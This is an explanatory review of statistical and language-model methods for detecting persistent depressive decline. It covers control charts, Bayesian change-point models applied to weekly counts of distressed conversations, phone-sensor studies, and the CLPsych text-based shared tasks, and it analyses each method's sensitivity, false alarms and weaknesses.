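Smit and Snippe (2022), in *Real-time monitoring of increases in restlessness to assess idiographic risk of recurrence*, tested the method on 41 people from the Dutch study of patients stopping antidepressants. Participants gave ratings five times a day, and the first 28 days served as the baseline. The chart tracked one item, "I feel restless", chosen because the two people who relapsed in a seven-person pilot study had both noticed restlessness beforehand. Charts of that item had flagged both of them and none of the other five.

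In the larger group, restlessness rose significantly in 15 of the 22 people whose depression returned, a sensitivity of 68.2%. It also rose significantly in 5 of the 19 who stayed well, which gives a specificity of 73.7%. Of the 15 correct alarms, 14 came before the first day the relapse could have begun, 12 of them at least a week before and 10 at least a month before.

The chart detected a shift in restlessness that had already happened, though the researchers describe this as forecasting. Restlessness tended to rise before the core symptoms of depression did, so how much warning a chart gives depends on what it tracks. The tutorial by Smit and colleagues applies the method to the man who stopped taking venlafaxine. His restlessness passed the limit on day 51, about 76 days before his relapse, but his ratings of feeling down did not stay above it until day 139, 12 days after the relapse.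 His dose had started to fall on day 42, though, so withdrawal may again explain the restlessness.

False alarms in the trial were about as common as expected from its design. Smit and Snippe set L at 2.56, which gives an average of 318 days before a false alarm, and monitored people for about 94 days after the baseline. At a steady rate, about 26% of people who stay well would have a false alarm in that time, and 5 of the 19 who stayed well (26%) did. The specificity of 73.7% therefore applies to about three months of monitoring. Over a year with the same settings, about two thirds of people who stay well would have at least one false alarm.

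The 28-day baseline was also far from ideal, because participants were already reducing their medication and some may already have been getting worse. Restlessness later fell significantly in 11 of the 19 people who stayed well, possibly because people tend to rate themselves worse at the start of a study. Either problem would set the limits too high and hide real rises, so a cleaner baseline might improve sensitivity. However, the researchers changed L to correct an error in their published analysis plan, which makes the test slightly less independent of the data than intended.

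*Recurrence of depression can be foreseen by monitoring mental states* (2023) applied charts to other feelings in the same 41 people. Repetitive negative thinking, meaning worry and negative thoughts about oneself, was the most sensitive sign. High-arousal negative affect, a combination of stress, irritation and restlessness, was the most specific.

| Rise detected in | People who relapsed | People who stayed well | Share of alarms that were right |
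|---|---|---|---|
| Restlessness | 15 of 22 | 5 of 19 | 75% |
| Repetitive negative thinking | 18 of 22 | 8 of 19 | 69% |
| High-arousal negative affect | 10 of 22 | 2 of 19 | 83% |

The last column looks good because more than half of these people relapsed. If one person in a hundred declined, about one in 39 restlessness alarms would be correct.

The results held up when the researchers changed the chart's settings, but not when they used fewer observations per day. A calculation suggests this is because averages of fewer ratings vary more. Suppose single ratings vary independently around the day's level with an SD of 15 points. The average of five ratings then has an SD of 6.7, so a lasting rise of 10 points is 1.5 SD and crosses the chart's limit on day 5. With one rating a day, the same rise is only 0.67 SD and doesn't cross the limit until day 17, again ignoring noise.

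Researchers can also chart how much a person's ratings vary instead of how high they are. *Monitoring emotional intensity and variability to forecast depression recurrence in real time* (2024) did this with the same 41 people. Depending on the emotion, rising variability preceded 23–36% of relapses and caused false alarms in 0–16% of those who stayed well. These alarms seldom coincided with the ones based on averages, so for most emotions the two together detected relapse better than averages alone. But all these findings come from the same 22 relapses, so they don't confirm one another, and a different measure may work best in another group.

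### Borrowing a baseline

Simulations suggest that a chart needs at least 50 days of baseline data. That is a lot to ask of someone who has just started using an app, and they may not be well on some of those days. *Forecasting the Onset of Depression With Limited Baseline Data Only* (Schat, Tuerlinckx and colleagues, 2024) examines whether other people's data could make up for limited baseline data.

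They had 14 days of ratings from each of 145 healthy people but treated only the first two to seven days as known. One approach calculated each person's limit from those few days alone. The other used a multilevel model to combine them with ratings from 762 healthy people in five earlier studies. Such a model estimates how much people differ in their average mood and in how much their mood varies. It then pulls each person's estimates towards the group's, most strongly when that person has provided little data.

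Borrowing from earlier studies helped most with the standard deviation, which is hard to estimate from a few days. With two days of data, its average squared error fell from 17.4 to 7.4. Borrowing helped less with the mean. From the third day on, a person's own average was more accurate than the borrowed estimate, partly because the people in the earlier studies had been in better moods.

The researchers then simulated a month of monitoring in which half of the people had a lasting worsening. For a small change and a two-day baseline, borrowing raised sensitivity from 58% to 63% and lowered specificity from 56% to 53%. For a change twice as large and a seven-day baseline, both approaches detected nearly everyone who had worsened. Specificity was puzzlingly low, at only 54% even with limits based on each person's full 14 days. A chart set for one false alarm in 370 days should flag fewer than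 one healthy person in ten within a month. The comparison between the two approaches is therefore more useful than the accuracy of either one. Schat and colleagues recommend borrowed baselines where a false alarm does little harm, such as when it leads only to a follow-up question.

Some items don't vary at baseline. Someone who never reports self-harm when well has an SD of zero on that item, so the formula breaks down. In their tutorial, Smit and colleagues suggest setting the limit to zero by hand, so that any report of self-harm raises an alarm.

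### Weekly forms and phone sensors

Answering five questionnaires a day is a heavy burden, so researchers have tried charts on data that are easier to collect, with much weaker results.

Vazquez-Montes, Stevens and colleagues (2018), in *Control charts for monitoring mood stability as a predictor of severe episodes*, used weekly questionnaires from 146 people with bipolar disorder. The baseline was eight weeks without an episode. The charts gave a warning in the four weeks before 22 of 67 depressive episodes, a sensitivity of 33%, and only 9% of the warnings were followed by an episode within four weeks. For mania the figures were 30% and 7%. Limits based on each person's own baseline did no better than limits shared by everyone, as would be expected if eight scores are too few to describe a person's normal range.

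These figures aren't directly comparable with those from the antidepressant trial. Vazquez-Montes and colleagues counted every warning separately and gave each only four weeks to come true. Smit and Snippe counted people and accepted a rise months before the relapse. The bipolar study also used Shewhart's rules, which did poorly in the later simulations. Still, a patient receiving the warnings would have found more than nine in ten wrong.

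Phones can record movement without asking the user anything. *Predicting Affective Episodes in Bipolar Disorder Using Statistical Process Control Analysis* (Guth, Bittendorf and colleagues, 2026) used 10,213 days of GPS data from 28 people with bipolar disorder. A psychologist interviewed the participants every two weeks, and they had 26 depressive and 20 manic or hypomanic episodes during the study. The researchers charted how many places each person visited per day, how often they moved between places, and how long they typically stayed. The researchers expected people to visit fewer places and stay longer before and during depression, and to do the reverse with mania.

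A few patients' charts looked just like that. For clinical use, the researchers required a measure to detect half of the episodes while staying below the limit on 95% of healthy days. Across the whole group, none of the three measures met this standard, even when the charts were tuned on the same data. After correction for multiple tests, only time spent in one place still differed from healthy periods, and only in the first week of mania and in depressions that had lasted more than two weeks. None of the measures reliably distinguished the two weeks before an episode from healthy periods.

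The more likely explanation is that people's movements change for many reasons besides their mood. Poor baselines are a less likely one, since they came from periods that the interviews had confirmed as healthy. Ludwig, Bittendorf and colleagues, in *Predicting depressive and manic episodes in patients with bipolar disorder*, had already charted more standard phone data from the same study. According to Guth and colleagues, the passive data, which phones recorded in the background, did not detect episodes reliably and people's own mood ratings did better, but personal control limits were no better than established clinical cutoffs.

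### Allowing for a bad day

On an ordinary chart, a score of 40 counts the same on a quiet Tuesday as on the day of a quarrel. Schreuder and colleagues developed two ways to adjust the score for its context before it enters the running average. The contexts they considered were negative events and weekends, when people tend to feel a little better.

Their z-method sorts the baseline days into four groups: weekdays and weekend days, each with and without a negative event. It calculates a mean and SD for each group and standardises a new score against days of the same kind. Suppose someone averages 20 on ordinary weekdays (SD 8) and 32 on weekdays with a negative event (SD 10). A score of 40 then has a z-score of 2.5 on an ordinary weekday but only 0.8 on a weekday with a negative event, such as a quarrel.

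The modelling method fits an equation to the baseline,

expected score = b₀ + b₁ × event + b₂ × weekend,

where event and weekend are each 1 or 0. It subtracts the expected score from each new one and charts the standardised remainder. This allows the person's average to depend on context but not the spread of their scores. Unlike the z-method, it can also handle context that comes in degrees, such as how bad an event was.

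The researchers tested both methods on more than 100 million simulated series of daily ratings, each with 300 days of baseline. Negative events raised the day's score by 0.5 to 1.5 SD, and the onset of depression raised all later scores by up to 1.5 SD. When depression set in, the modelling method signalled it an average of 1 to 13 observations earlier than an ordinary chart, and the z-method up to 16 observations earlier, which could mean two weeks with one rating a day.

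The adjusted charts gained the most speed on average when context had strong effects and depression had a small one. A large depression effect showed up quickly on any chart. Even with strong context effects and a depression effect of 0.5 SD, the adjusted charts were faster in only 60–62% of simulations and equally fast in 17–20%, so they were slower in about a fifth.

All this assumes that events are recorded correctly. When the researchers switched the event labels on 10–30% of the monitored days, false alarms from the adjusted charts came earlier, especially where events had strong effects. If the record misses a quarrel, the adjustment doesn't account for the high score that day. If it contains a quarrel that never happened, an ordinary score looks unusually good. Both errors make the adjusted scores vary more than in the baseline, so the running average crosses its limit more often.

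In the simulations, each event affected only the day it happened, whereas a bereavement or a long job search weighs on people for weeks. Events were also no more frequent during depression than before it, but someone who is becoming depressed may quarrel more often. A chart that adjusts for every quarrel could then hide part of the decline.

A 28-day baseline can also be too short for the z-method, although Schreuder and colleagues expect this method to need less baseline data than the modelling method. Those 28 days include only eight weekend days. If negative events happen on one day in five, on average fewer than two of those weekend days would include a negative event, which is too few to estimate a standard deviation.

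For the man who stopped taking venlafaxine, the z-method and an ordinary chart gave warnings at about the same time for most of the 12 feelings tracked. The two exceptions were a rise in suspicion, which the z-method flagged 25 days earlier, and a rise in loneliness, which only the z-method flagged. Both warnings were brief. The loneliness warning probably occurred because his loneliness had varied very little on baseline weekdays with a negative event, so even a modest score on such a day counted as extreme.

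### How long an alarm must last

Schreuder and colleagues, like most researchers who use these charts, judged the charts by their first alarm, whether or not it lasted. They doubt that an isolated alarm deserves much trust, and they call for research on how long an alarm should last before it counts.

It can be easy to tell in hindsight whether a shift was lasting. The venlafaxine patient's ratings of feeling down briefly left the normal range around days 92 and 126, and the tutorial by Smit and colleagues treats both as probable false alarms. The second time, the day before his relapse, the ratings fell below the range, meaning that he felt unusually well. But someone following the chart live on day 92 would not have known what came next.

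One rule would be to wait until the average has been above the limit for 14 days in a row, to match the definition of persistent decline. In the noise-free examples, this would filter out the four-day spike, though only by a day if extreme scores were not capped. It would still count the bereavement as a decline, and it would confirm a lasting rise of 1 SD on day 21 instead of day 8. It might never confirm a small but real shift, because the average could hover around the limit without staying above it for 14 days in a row. Waiting also adds less evidence than it seems to, since each day's average carries over 90% of the previous one, so even a false alarm tends to last several days.

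How long an alarm lasts also depends on which days count as the baseline. The tutorial by Smit and colleagues also describes a patient with depression and past amphetamine use whose grandmother died on day 45 of a 114-day study. A chart based on the 44 days before her death showed a rise in feeling down soon afterwards. The rise began as a normal response to a death, but it lasted until the end of the study. The researchers then extended the baseline to day 74, when the first COVID-19 lockdown began, which added a month of grief. The chart's limits moved up and widened, and the patient now seemed to have recovered between the two events. A system that kept updating its baseline with recent weeks could make the same mistake and gradually come to treat a decline as the person's normal state.

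A first alarm can also lead to closer monitoring instead of an immediate judgment. *The ILIA study*, a trial of relapse monitoring for people with schizophrenia, works this way, although its warnings come from a different algorithm. Patients normally fill in a questionnaire about ten early warning signs once a week. After a warning, the app notifies both patient and clinicians, prompts the patient to fill in the questionnaire twice a week, and becomes more sensitive to further deterioration. This provides extra answers when they are most needed, without requiring them from patients who are doing well.

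## The view that the time of a change should be inferred with its uncertainty

Bayesian change-point models estimate how likely it is that a change happened and when, whereas a control chart only raises an alarm. A therapist might learn from such a model that a patient has probably got worse, most likely five weeks ago but possibly six.

### How the method works

The standard method comes from *Bayesian Online Changepoint Detection* (Adams and MacKay, 2007). It assumes that the data fall into stretches, each with its own fixed level, separated by change points. It keeps a probability for each possible run length, meaning the number of observations since the last change point, rather than choosing a single date for the change.

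Updating the list requires two quantities. The hazard, H, is the probability, before seeing the data, that a change falls between one observation and the next. With weekly data, a hazard of 1 in 50 means one change every 50 weeks on average. The predictive probability, π(r), is how likely the new observation is if the current run has length r, based only on the data in that run.

When an observation arrives, every run length either grows by one or drops to zero:

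new P(r + 1) = P(r) × π(r) × (1 − H)

new P(0) = sum over all r of P(r) × π(r) × H

The method then divides these by their total so they add up to 1. A run length of zero means that the next observation starts a new stretch, so the method predicts it from the prior alone, without using any earlier observations of the person. The list of run lengths grows by one entry with each observation, so Adams and MacKay suggest dropping those whose probability has become negligible.

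A long run gives more precise predictions than a new one, so an ordinary week is evidence for the long run. A surprising week is less improbable under the new run's vaguer predictions, so it is evidence for a recent change. Because H is small, one surprising week is seldom enough to infer a change, but several in a row soon are.

### Counting distressed conversations

Suppose an assistant counts how many distressed conversations a user has each week. The usual model for such counts is the Poisson distribution, which describes events that occur independently at a steady rate. Nobody knows the user's rate, so the model represents it with a Gamma distribution. The prior in this example is Gamma(1,1), which has an average of one conversation a week and makes higher rates steadily less likely. After n weeks with S conversations in total, it becomes Gamma(1 + S, 1 + n), with an average of (1 +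 S)/(1 + n). The probability of x conversations in the next week is then

π = C(S + x, x) × ((n + 1)/(n + 2))^(S + 1) × (1/(n + 2))^x,

where C(S + x, x) is the number of ways to choose x items out of S + x. Adams and MacKay used the same prior for weekly counts of coal-mining explosions that killed ten or more people.

The user has one distressed conversation a week for eight weeks and then four a week. By week 9, the old run has n = 8 weeks and S = 8 distressed conversations. The probability of four distressed conversations that week is 0.019 if the old run continues and 1/32, or 0.031, if a new run has begun. The evidence therefore favours a change by a factor of only 1.6. With a hazard of 1 in 50, the odds of a change in week 9 rise from 1 to 49 to about 1 to 30.

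In week 10, the old run has absorbed one bad week and expects slightly more conversations than before. It gives another four a probability of 0.036. The run that began in week 9 now expects a high rate and gives them 0.114, so the odds more than triple. They pass even in the fifth week:

| Weeks at four conversations | Odds of a change in week 9, against no change at all | Probability that a worse stretch began at least 14 days ago |
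|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.03 | 10% |
| 2 | 0.11 | 23% |
| 3 | 0.29 | 40% |
| 4 | 0.66 | 58% |
| 5 | 1.3 | 72% |
| 6 | 2.4 | 82% |

The last column turns the output into a statement about persistence. It comes from the full list of run lengths rather than from a comparison of two possibilities. To get it, one adds up the probabilities of all runs that have lasted at least two weeks and have a higher average than the weeks before them. (The figures leave aside the constant 2% chance that a new run starts next week.)

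The persistence probability is higher than the odds suggest because the exact date of the change matters little when deciding whether someone has been worse for a fortnight. After five weeks at the higher rate, the model assigns a 40% probability to a change in week 9, 13% to one in week 8, 27% to no change, and the remaining 20% to changes in other weeks.

Now suppose week 9 is a single bad week and the user then returns to one conversation a week. The odds of a change in week 9 fall from 1:30 to about 1:47 after one normal week, and to 1:61 after two. The persistence probability stays at about 10%, but most of that has little to do with the bad week. Even in week 8, after eight identical counts, the model gave a 7% probability to a change in either direction at least two weeks earlier, because the hazard always allows for changes too small to see.

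The method separates a bad week from a lasting shift, but it needs about a month of weekly counts to do so. It also uses only past data, so it can't distinguish a lasting decline from a long reaction to a bereavement.

### Where the hazard comes from

The answer depends heavily on a number that the user's own data barely determine. With the same counts and the same prior, the odds pass even at very different times:

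| Hazard per week | Week at the higher rate in which the odds pass even |
|---|---|
| 1 in 10 | 3rd |
| 1 in 50 | 5th |
| 1 in 200 | 8th |
| 1 in 1,000 | 12th |

The hazard affects a warning's probability much as the share of people in decline affects the positive predictive value. If the hazard matches how often people really change, and the rest of the model is right too, about 72% of the warnings given a probability of 72% will be correct. This is an advantage over a chart, whose alarms have no such probability attached. But a hazard of 1 in 50 implies that each user changes about once a year. If lasting declines are much rarer, as they probably are among all users of an assistant, the model's probabilities will be too high.

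The prior matters as well. Gamma(1,1) allows a wide range of rates. Gamma(1, 0.25), with an average of four conversations a week, makes the user's new rate more plausible, and the odds pass 1 to 1 in the fourth week. Gamma(10,10) has the same average as Gamma(1,1) but assumes almost every stretch has a rate close to one a week. With that prior, the odds don't pass 1 to 1 until the 12th week. More data would eventually outweigh any of these priors, but a system meant to detect a decline within weeks has to work before then.

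One could estimate both the hazard and the prior from many users' data, much as Schat and colleagues used other people's baselines for control charts. But this would require records of when people actually declined, which an assistant doesn't have.

### Posting frequency

Hills, Tsakalidis and colleagues (2023), in *Creation and evaluation of timelines for longitudinal user posts*, applied the Poisson-Gamma version to the number of posts people made each day. They wanted to find periods worth reading closely in long posting histories, and assumed that people post more or less often when their mood changes. They compared the dates the method flagged with mood changes that human annotators had marked in 500 timelines from TalkLife, a peer-support app, and 139 from Reddit. A flagged date counted as correct if it fell within five days of a marked change, whether the person's mood had improved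 or worsened.

The expected time between changes was about 1,000 days in the setting tuned on TalkLife and 10 days in the general setting, which used the Gamma(1,1) prior.

| Method | TalkLife: flagged dates that were right | TalkLife: mood changes found | Reddit: flagged dates that were right | Reddit: mood changes found |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Change points, tuned setting | 68% | 49% | 81% | 5% |
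| Change points, general setting | 61% | 54% | 71% | 11% |
| Keywords from a suicide-risk list | 73% | 43% | 70% | 63% |
| One random day | 57% | 1% | 56% | 1% |

The TalkLife results are less impressive when compared with the last row. The timelines covered at most two weeks, so a random day often fell within five days of a mood change. Hills and colleagues had also used the tuned version to select those timelines, and they added the Reddit data to guard against this bias. On Reddit, the flagged dates were clearly better than random ones, but the method missed about nine in ten mood changes or more, while a simple keyword search found most of them.

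A method that is usually right but misses a lot can be good enough for choosing what to annotate, and Hills and colleagues say that this was their priority. Missing a lot is a serious weakness, though, when the aim is to notice decline. They suggest that the method tends to flag when someone goes from posting often to posting rarely, which may explain why it did worse with margins below three days. Someone may post less because they feel worse, or because they feel better and no longer need the app.

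### Phones and the shape of a day

Phone data contain many more measurements per day than a count of posts, so a model of them can have dozens of parameters. Moreno-Muñoz, Ramírez and Artés-Rodríguez (2018) point out in *Change-Point Detection on Hierarchical Circadian Models* that a new run needs enough data to estimate its own parameters. With so many to estimate, the next change may come before the method has learned the current level, and short runs never gain much probability.

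A first model sorts days into a few types, such as a commuting day or a day at home, based on the distance travelled each hour and whether the person was at home. The change-point model then uses only the mix of types, so it doesn't count a weekend as a change but does detect when ordinary working days disappear. This approach also handles missing data, which are common because people switch their phones off or let the battery run down.

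The model was designed to detect relapse in psychiatric patients, but the person in its real-data test was a student in the researchers' laboratory, followed for 275 days. It correctly detected three main changes, none of which concerned mental health: the start and end of a period of work before a deadline during the holidays, and the Easter break.

In *Combining Continuous Smartphone Native Sensors Data Capture and Unsupervised Data Mining Techniques*, Berrouiguet, Ramírez and colleagues (2018) tried a similar approach on outpatients with depression in Madrid. Only nine of the 38 patients kept location tracking on for more than a month, and the researchers describe five of them in detail. In one woman the method detected several changes, including one in a period when her PHQ-9 score rose from 21 to 25. In another it detected none, although her score fell from 20 to 8 within a month. Her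 thinking and capacity for pleasure had improved, but her movements had stayed the same.

A third woman's score fell from 22 to 5 between June and September. The only change point came in December, when days with little movement became more common. She was sleeping better and had moved to a workplace that needed less commuting. A clinician who knew her could interpret the change correctly, but the location data alone would have suggested withdrawal.

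The largest test is *Passive detection of behavioral shifts for suicide attempt prevention* (Moreno-Muñoz, Romero-Medrano and colleagues, 2020). It followed 301 patients, all with at least one previous suicide attempt, for an average of 346 days. Their phones recorded movement, location, phone use and time at home. Hospital records showed 47 suicide attempts or emergency interventions. A detected change counted as a correct warning if it came within the week before an event.

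The area under the ROC curve was 0.71, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. But the events were rare, with 47 in about 104,000 days of monitoring, so only about 330 days, or 0.3%, fell in the week before an event. An area of 0.71 is compatible with a sensitivity and specificity of roughly 65% each. At those rates, only about one flagged day in 170 would fall in the week before an event, even in this high-risk group.

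Both this study and the one by Hills and colleagues reduced the probabilities to the most likely dates or run lengths, then compared those with events. They tested whether the dates were useful, but not whether a stated probability of 70% is right 70% of the time. The second test matters more to someone who wants to act on the persistence probability.

### One relapse, several tests

Change points can be detected without Bayesian methods. Barnett (2023), in *Non-asymptotic inference for multivariate change point detection*, reanalysed phone data from a patient with schizophrenia who relapsed and went into hospital after six weeks of monitoring. The data covered 39 days and seven behaviours, including time at home, distance travelled and calls. Barnett applied several tests to the week before the relapse. Hotelling's test, which looks for single unusual days, detected nothing, and nor did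 a cumulative-sum chart with either of two settings. A likelihood-ratio test, which compares the average before and after each possible date, found a change two days before the relapse (p = 0.041).

The patient had begun calling more people, returning more calls, spending more time out and travelling further from home. No single change was remarkable, but they all happened together. This is the best argument for combining several measurements, since a few days of one measurement rarely provide enough evidence. However, Barnett notes that a p-value like this would not be good enough in practice, because a system that tests every day has to correct for all those tests.

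Martin, Brook and colleagues (2026), in *Variance component score test for multivariate change point detection*, developed a more sensitive test and applied it to phone data from 41 adolescents and young adults with unstable moods. It tests for a change in the average or spread of many measurements at once, and estimates what is normal only from days before the possible change. In simulations, it usually outperformed the older methods. In the phone data, it found 99 change points in 31 people, while the three other methods found 31 to 33 each.

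The methods rarely agreed. On a scale from 0 to 1, where 1 means two methods found exactly the same change points, the overlap between pairs ranged from 0.02 to 0.15. Large, obvious changes in the young people's lives would probably have produced more overlap. People with more change points tended to sleep less efficiently and to be less keen on new experiences, but neither association remained significant after correction for multiple comparisons. The researchers attribute the large number of change points partly to using the same 5% threshold every day.

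### Looking every day

Martin, Satterthwaite and Barnett (2026) address this problem of repeated testing in *Sequential Control of False Positives in Online Change Point Detection*. In their simulations with one measurement, a daily test with a 5% threshold raised a false alarm in 31% of fortnights. The usual remedy, the Bonferroni correction, divides the permitted error rate by the number of tests. But tests on neighbouring days use mostly the same data, so their false alarms tend to coincide, and the correction is stricter than necessary.

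Instead, they choose a period, such as seven days, and decide what chance of a false alarm in any such period they will accept. They then simulate many series without a change, record the most extreme daily result in each period, and set the threshold so that only the accepted share of periods exceeds it. For a fortnight and an accepted rate of 20%, the results with one measurement were:

| Threshold | False alarm within 14 days | Detection of a 1 SD shift within 14 days |
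|---|---|---|
| 5% every day | 31% | 64% |
| Bonferroni | 11% | 45% |
| Calibrated by simulation | 22% | 57% |

Combining ten measurements, all of which shifted, raised detection with the calibrated threshold to 76%.

The researchers also applied the calibrated test to the same group of 41 young people, of whom 40 had enough data. They accepted a 20% chance of a false alarm per week and found 86 change points in 34 people. The earlier analysis found 99, but it also used a shorter baseline, so the difference doesn't measure the effect of the correction. A 20% weekly rate is high, since someone who never changed could expect around ten false alarms a year.

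There was no independent record of when these young people's behaviour had really changed, so Martin and colleagues can't say how many of the 86 change points were real, let alone clinically important. They present the analysis as an illustration. They do show how to hold false alarms to a stated rate when the data behave as in the simulations.

A Bayesian model has no separate correction for repeated looks, because the hazard already gives each possible change a low prior probability. If the model is right, its probabilities remain valid however often someone checks them. But if the hazard is too high, daily checking will produce frequent false warnings, as it does with an uncorrected test.

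### Gradual change and odd weeks

The method of Adams and MacKay assumes that a change is sudden and that the new level holds steady, but Smit and colleagues found that depression often returns gradually. Suppose that the user in the example has two distressed conversations a week in weeks 9 and 10, three in weeks 11 and 12, and four from week 13. In week 14, the odds of a change in week 9, against no change, are about 1 to 6. With a sudden jump to four, they would be 2.4 to 1. With the gradual rise, the odds don't pass 1 to 1 until week 18, more than a month after the user reached four a week.

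The method eventually detects the drift, but the date it gives has little meaning, since there was no single week in which the user got worse. *Detecting long-lived autodependency changes in a multivariate system via change point detection* raises the same concern about data from the man who stopped taking venlafaxine. If autocorrelation rises gradually before a relapse, a change-point method may detect the rise late, because it needs many observations in the new phase.

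Some researchers have relaxed the assumption. *The Use of Digitally Assessed Stress Levels to Model Change Processes* fits a model that allows both gradual and abrupt changes to the stress ratings of seven therapy patients. Kim, Basu and Banerjee (2025), in *Identification of Emotionally Stressful Periods Through Tracking Changes in Statistical Features*, argue that instant, lasting changes are unlikely in stress and phone data from older patients with mood disorders and chronic pain. Instead of single dates, they report intervals in which stress and behaviour change at about the same time. They find these intervals by comparing the 20 or 40 days before each date with the same number of days after it. Windows of that length make the results more stable, but they are better suited to reviewing past months than to warning of a change this week.

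Very unusual weeks cause the opposite problem. Suppose the user has 12 distressed conversations in week 9 instead of four, perhaps all during one terrible weekend. The probability of this is about 1 in 20 million under the old run and 1 in 8,000 under a new one. The odds of a change jump to 51 to 1 after that week, and they are still above 4 to 1 after the next week returns to normal. This happens because the Poisson model treats the 12 conversations as independent events, when one upsetting conversation often leads to another.

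*Doubly Robust Bayesian Inference for Non-Stationary Streaming Data with β-Divergences* (2018) identifies this weakness in the standard method, which finds many false change points when the data contain outliers. It introduces a version that limits the influence of any single extreme observation, and *Robust and Scalable Bayesian Online Changepoint Detection* (2023) makes such a version faster to compute. This robustness seems essential for monitoring mood, because a spike of distress is an outlier that the method must not mistake for a decline. But it may also delay the response to a real and sudden collapse.

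Neither version helps if the number of conversations labelled as distressed doesn't reflect how the user feels. A user may go from one distressed conversation a week to four because they feel worse, or because they have started to trust the assistant and now tell it what they used to tell a friend. A new phone, a change in working hours or an update to the labelling software could have the same effect. The rate would have changed in every case, and the model would give the same probability of a change.

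One response is to give the model better data. *Explainable Detection of Depression Status Shifts from User Digital Traces* (2026) uses a classifier to estimate how likely each of a user's digital traces is to indicate no, moderate or severe depression. It weights these probabilities by 0, 1 and 2, averages the resulting scores for each day, and looks for change points in the daily series. If the classifier is accurate, a score based on what people write reflects mood more closely than a count of how often they write.

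## The view that a language model can read the change from the text

A daily score can show that someone feels worse, but not why. People who write to an assistant often give the reason, so some researchers want a language model to read what a person wrote and judge whether that person has changed.

### What the words add

A user can tell the assistant what caused a bad day. Schreuder and colleagues adjusted control charts for context, which requires a correct record of events, and a message about a fight with a sister provides one without a questionnaire. The woman in Madrid whose phone data looked like withdrawal had only moved to a workplace closer to home, and she might well have mentioned the move in a chat.

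People also say when their troubles began. "I haven't slept properly since March" gives an onset in one sentence, while the change-point model needed about a month of weekly counts to detect a shift with fair confidence. People may also describe what they were like before, which gives a newly installed assistant a rough baseline.

A reader can also usually tell what an event means to the person, such as whether someone who lost a job hated it or had built their life around it. A chart that adjusts for context records the lost job as a negative event in both cases.

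All of this evidence is weaker than it looks. The dates come from memory, which experience sampling was designed to avoid relying on, and people can be wrong about causes. Rottenberg's parents, for example, blamed her job search, and a model that read about the search might have drawn the same conclusion.

### Scoring or judging

A language model can score each conversation separately, and researchers can then use a control chart or change-point model to look for a shift in the scores. The language model needs no memory of earlier conversations, and researchers can set the rate of false alarms in the usual way. However, the reasons for each score are lost unless the language model also records events.

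Alternatively, the model reads the whole history and judges directly whether the person has got worse. This lets it consider what the messages mean and what caused any distress. However, the method relies on the model to compare messages written months apart, and it has no parameter like the control chart's L for setting the false alarm rate.

### Moments of change

*Identifying Moments of Change from Longitudinal User Text* (Tsakalidis, Nanni and colleagues, 2022) defined a task for posts on TalkLife, a peer-support app, and much of the research on this problem goes back to it. The dataset has 18,702 posts in 500 timelines from 500 users. Each timeline covers about two weeks around a change in how often the person posted.

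Annotators looked for two kinds of change. A switch is a sudden shift in mood from positive to negative or the reverse. An escalation is a gradual progression, from neutral or negative to more negative, or from neutral or positive to more positive. The annotators marked the start of each switch, the most extreme post of each escalation, and the other posts that belonged to each change. A label counted only if at least two of the three annotators agreed on it, which left 2,018 posts in escalations and 885 in switches.

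The three annotators often disagreed. Of the posts that at least one of them placed in an escalation, at least two agreed on 50% and all three agreed on 19%. For switches, the figures were 30% and 8%. The only native English speaker marked almost twice as many switches as either of the others, many of them very subtle.

An invented timeline shows how the labels work:

| Message | Day | What the person writes | Label |
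|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | Wants a recipe for a birthday dinner and is looking forward to it | None |
| 2 | 3 | The dinner went well | None |
| 3 | 4 | A manager humiliated them in a meeting and they feel sick about it | Switch |
| 4 | 5 | They can't stop thinking about the meeting | Switch |
| 5 | 7 | The manager has apologised, and they want help with an email | None |
| 6 | 10 | They have slept badly for days and can't be bothered to cook | Escalation |
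| 7 | 13 | They have cancelled on a friend again and feel useless | Escalation |
| 8 | 15 | They see no point in anything | Escalation (peak) |

Suppose that a model places the switch one message late, at messages 4 and 5. Under strict marking, only one of its two predictions is right. That seems harsh, since a therapist would hardly mind a delay of one message, so Tsakalidis and colleagues added measures that give credit for near misses. One accepts any prediction within a margin of w posts:

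precision = predictions within w posts of a true label / all predictions

recall = predictions within w posts of a true label / all true labels

Each prediction can count only once. With a margin of one post, the late model gets a perfect score on both. Another measure compares whole stretches of posts by dividing the number of posts in both the true and predicted stretches by the number in at least one of them. Here the stretches share one post out of three, so the score is 0.33.

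The labels do not correspond to transient distress and persistent decline. The switch on day 4 ended by day 7, so it was transient distress. The escalation that began on day 10 is closer to a decline, but it would have to last until day 24 to meet the two-week minimum, and the timeline stops on day 15. The real TalkLife timelines are also too short. A two-week decline could fit into one only if it began at the start, leaving no ordinary days to compare it with.

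### Scores from 2022

The usual measure of success in this research is F1, which combines precision (the share of flagged posts that are right) and recall (the share of true cases found):

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall).

It is more informative than simple accuracy here, because a model that never reported a change would have been right about 84.5% of the TalkLife posts. Tsakalidis and colleagues tested small models from before ChatGPT, so the scores are mainly of historical interest:

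| Method | F1 for escalations | F1 for switches |
|---|---|---|
| Random labels in the right proportions | 0.11 | 0.05 |
| Best model reading one post at a time | 0.44 | 0.29 |
| Best model reading posts in sequence | 0.51 | 0.32 |

Reading the posts in order helped, mostly by reducing false alarms. The best model was better at finding long escalations than short ones, which is encouraging for detecting decline.

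The model's mistakes on switches are less encouraging, because it mostly found switches in joyful or optimistic posts and missed the vast majority of the rest. Low mood is common on TalkLife, so the model had apparently learned to treat a negative tone as normal and a positive one as the change. In one paraphrased timeline, a user sent cheerful wishes to everyone, then wrote about not wanting to deal with anyone and about a painful leg. The model labelled the cheerful posts as switches and missed the drop in mood.

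### The shared tasks

CLPsych, a workshop on computational linguistics and clinical psychology, then made the problem a shared task, in which the organisers give every team the same data and compare their systems on posts whose labels the teams haven't seen. Tsakalidis, Chim and colleagues (2022) describe this first shared task on moments of change in *Overview of the CLPsych 2022 Shared Task*. Teams had to find switches and escalations, and then estimate each user's level of suicide risk. The second part was meant to show whether knowing about mood changes helps in assessing risk.

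The 2025 task was closer to the scoring approach. *Overview of the CLPsych 2025 Shared Task* (Tseriotou, Chim and colleagues, 2025) describes how systems rated each Reddit post from 1 to 10 for the writer's social, occupational and psychological functioning, with a score of 4 or less meaning serious impairment. Systems also had to quote the passages that showed healthy or unhealthy states of mind and summarise how these states changed over the timeline. A clinician can check these quotations more easily than a score alone.

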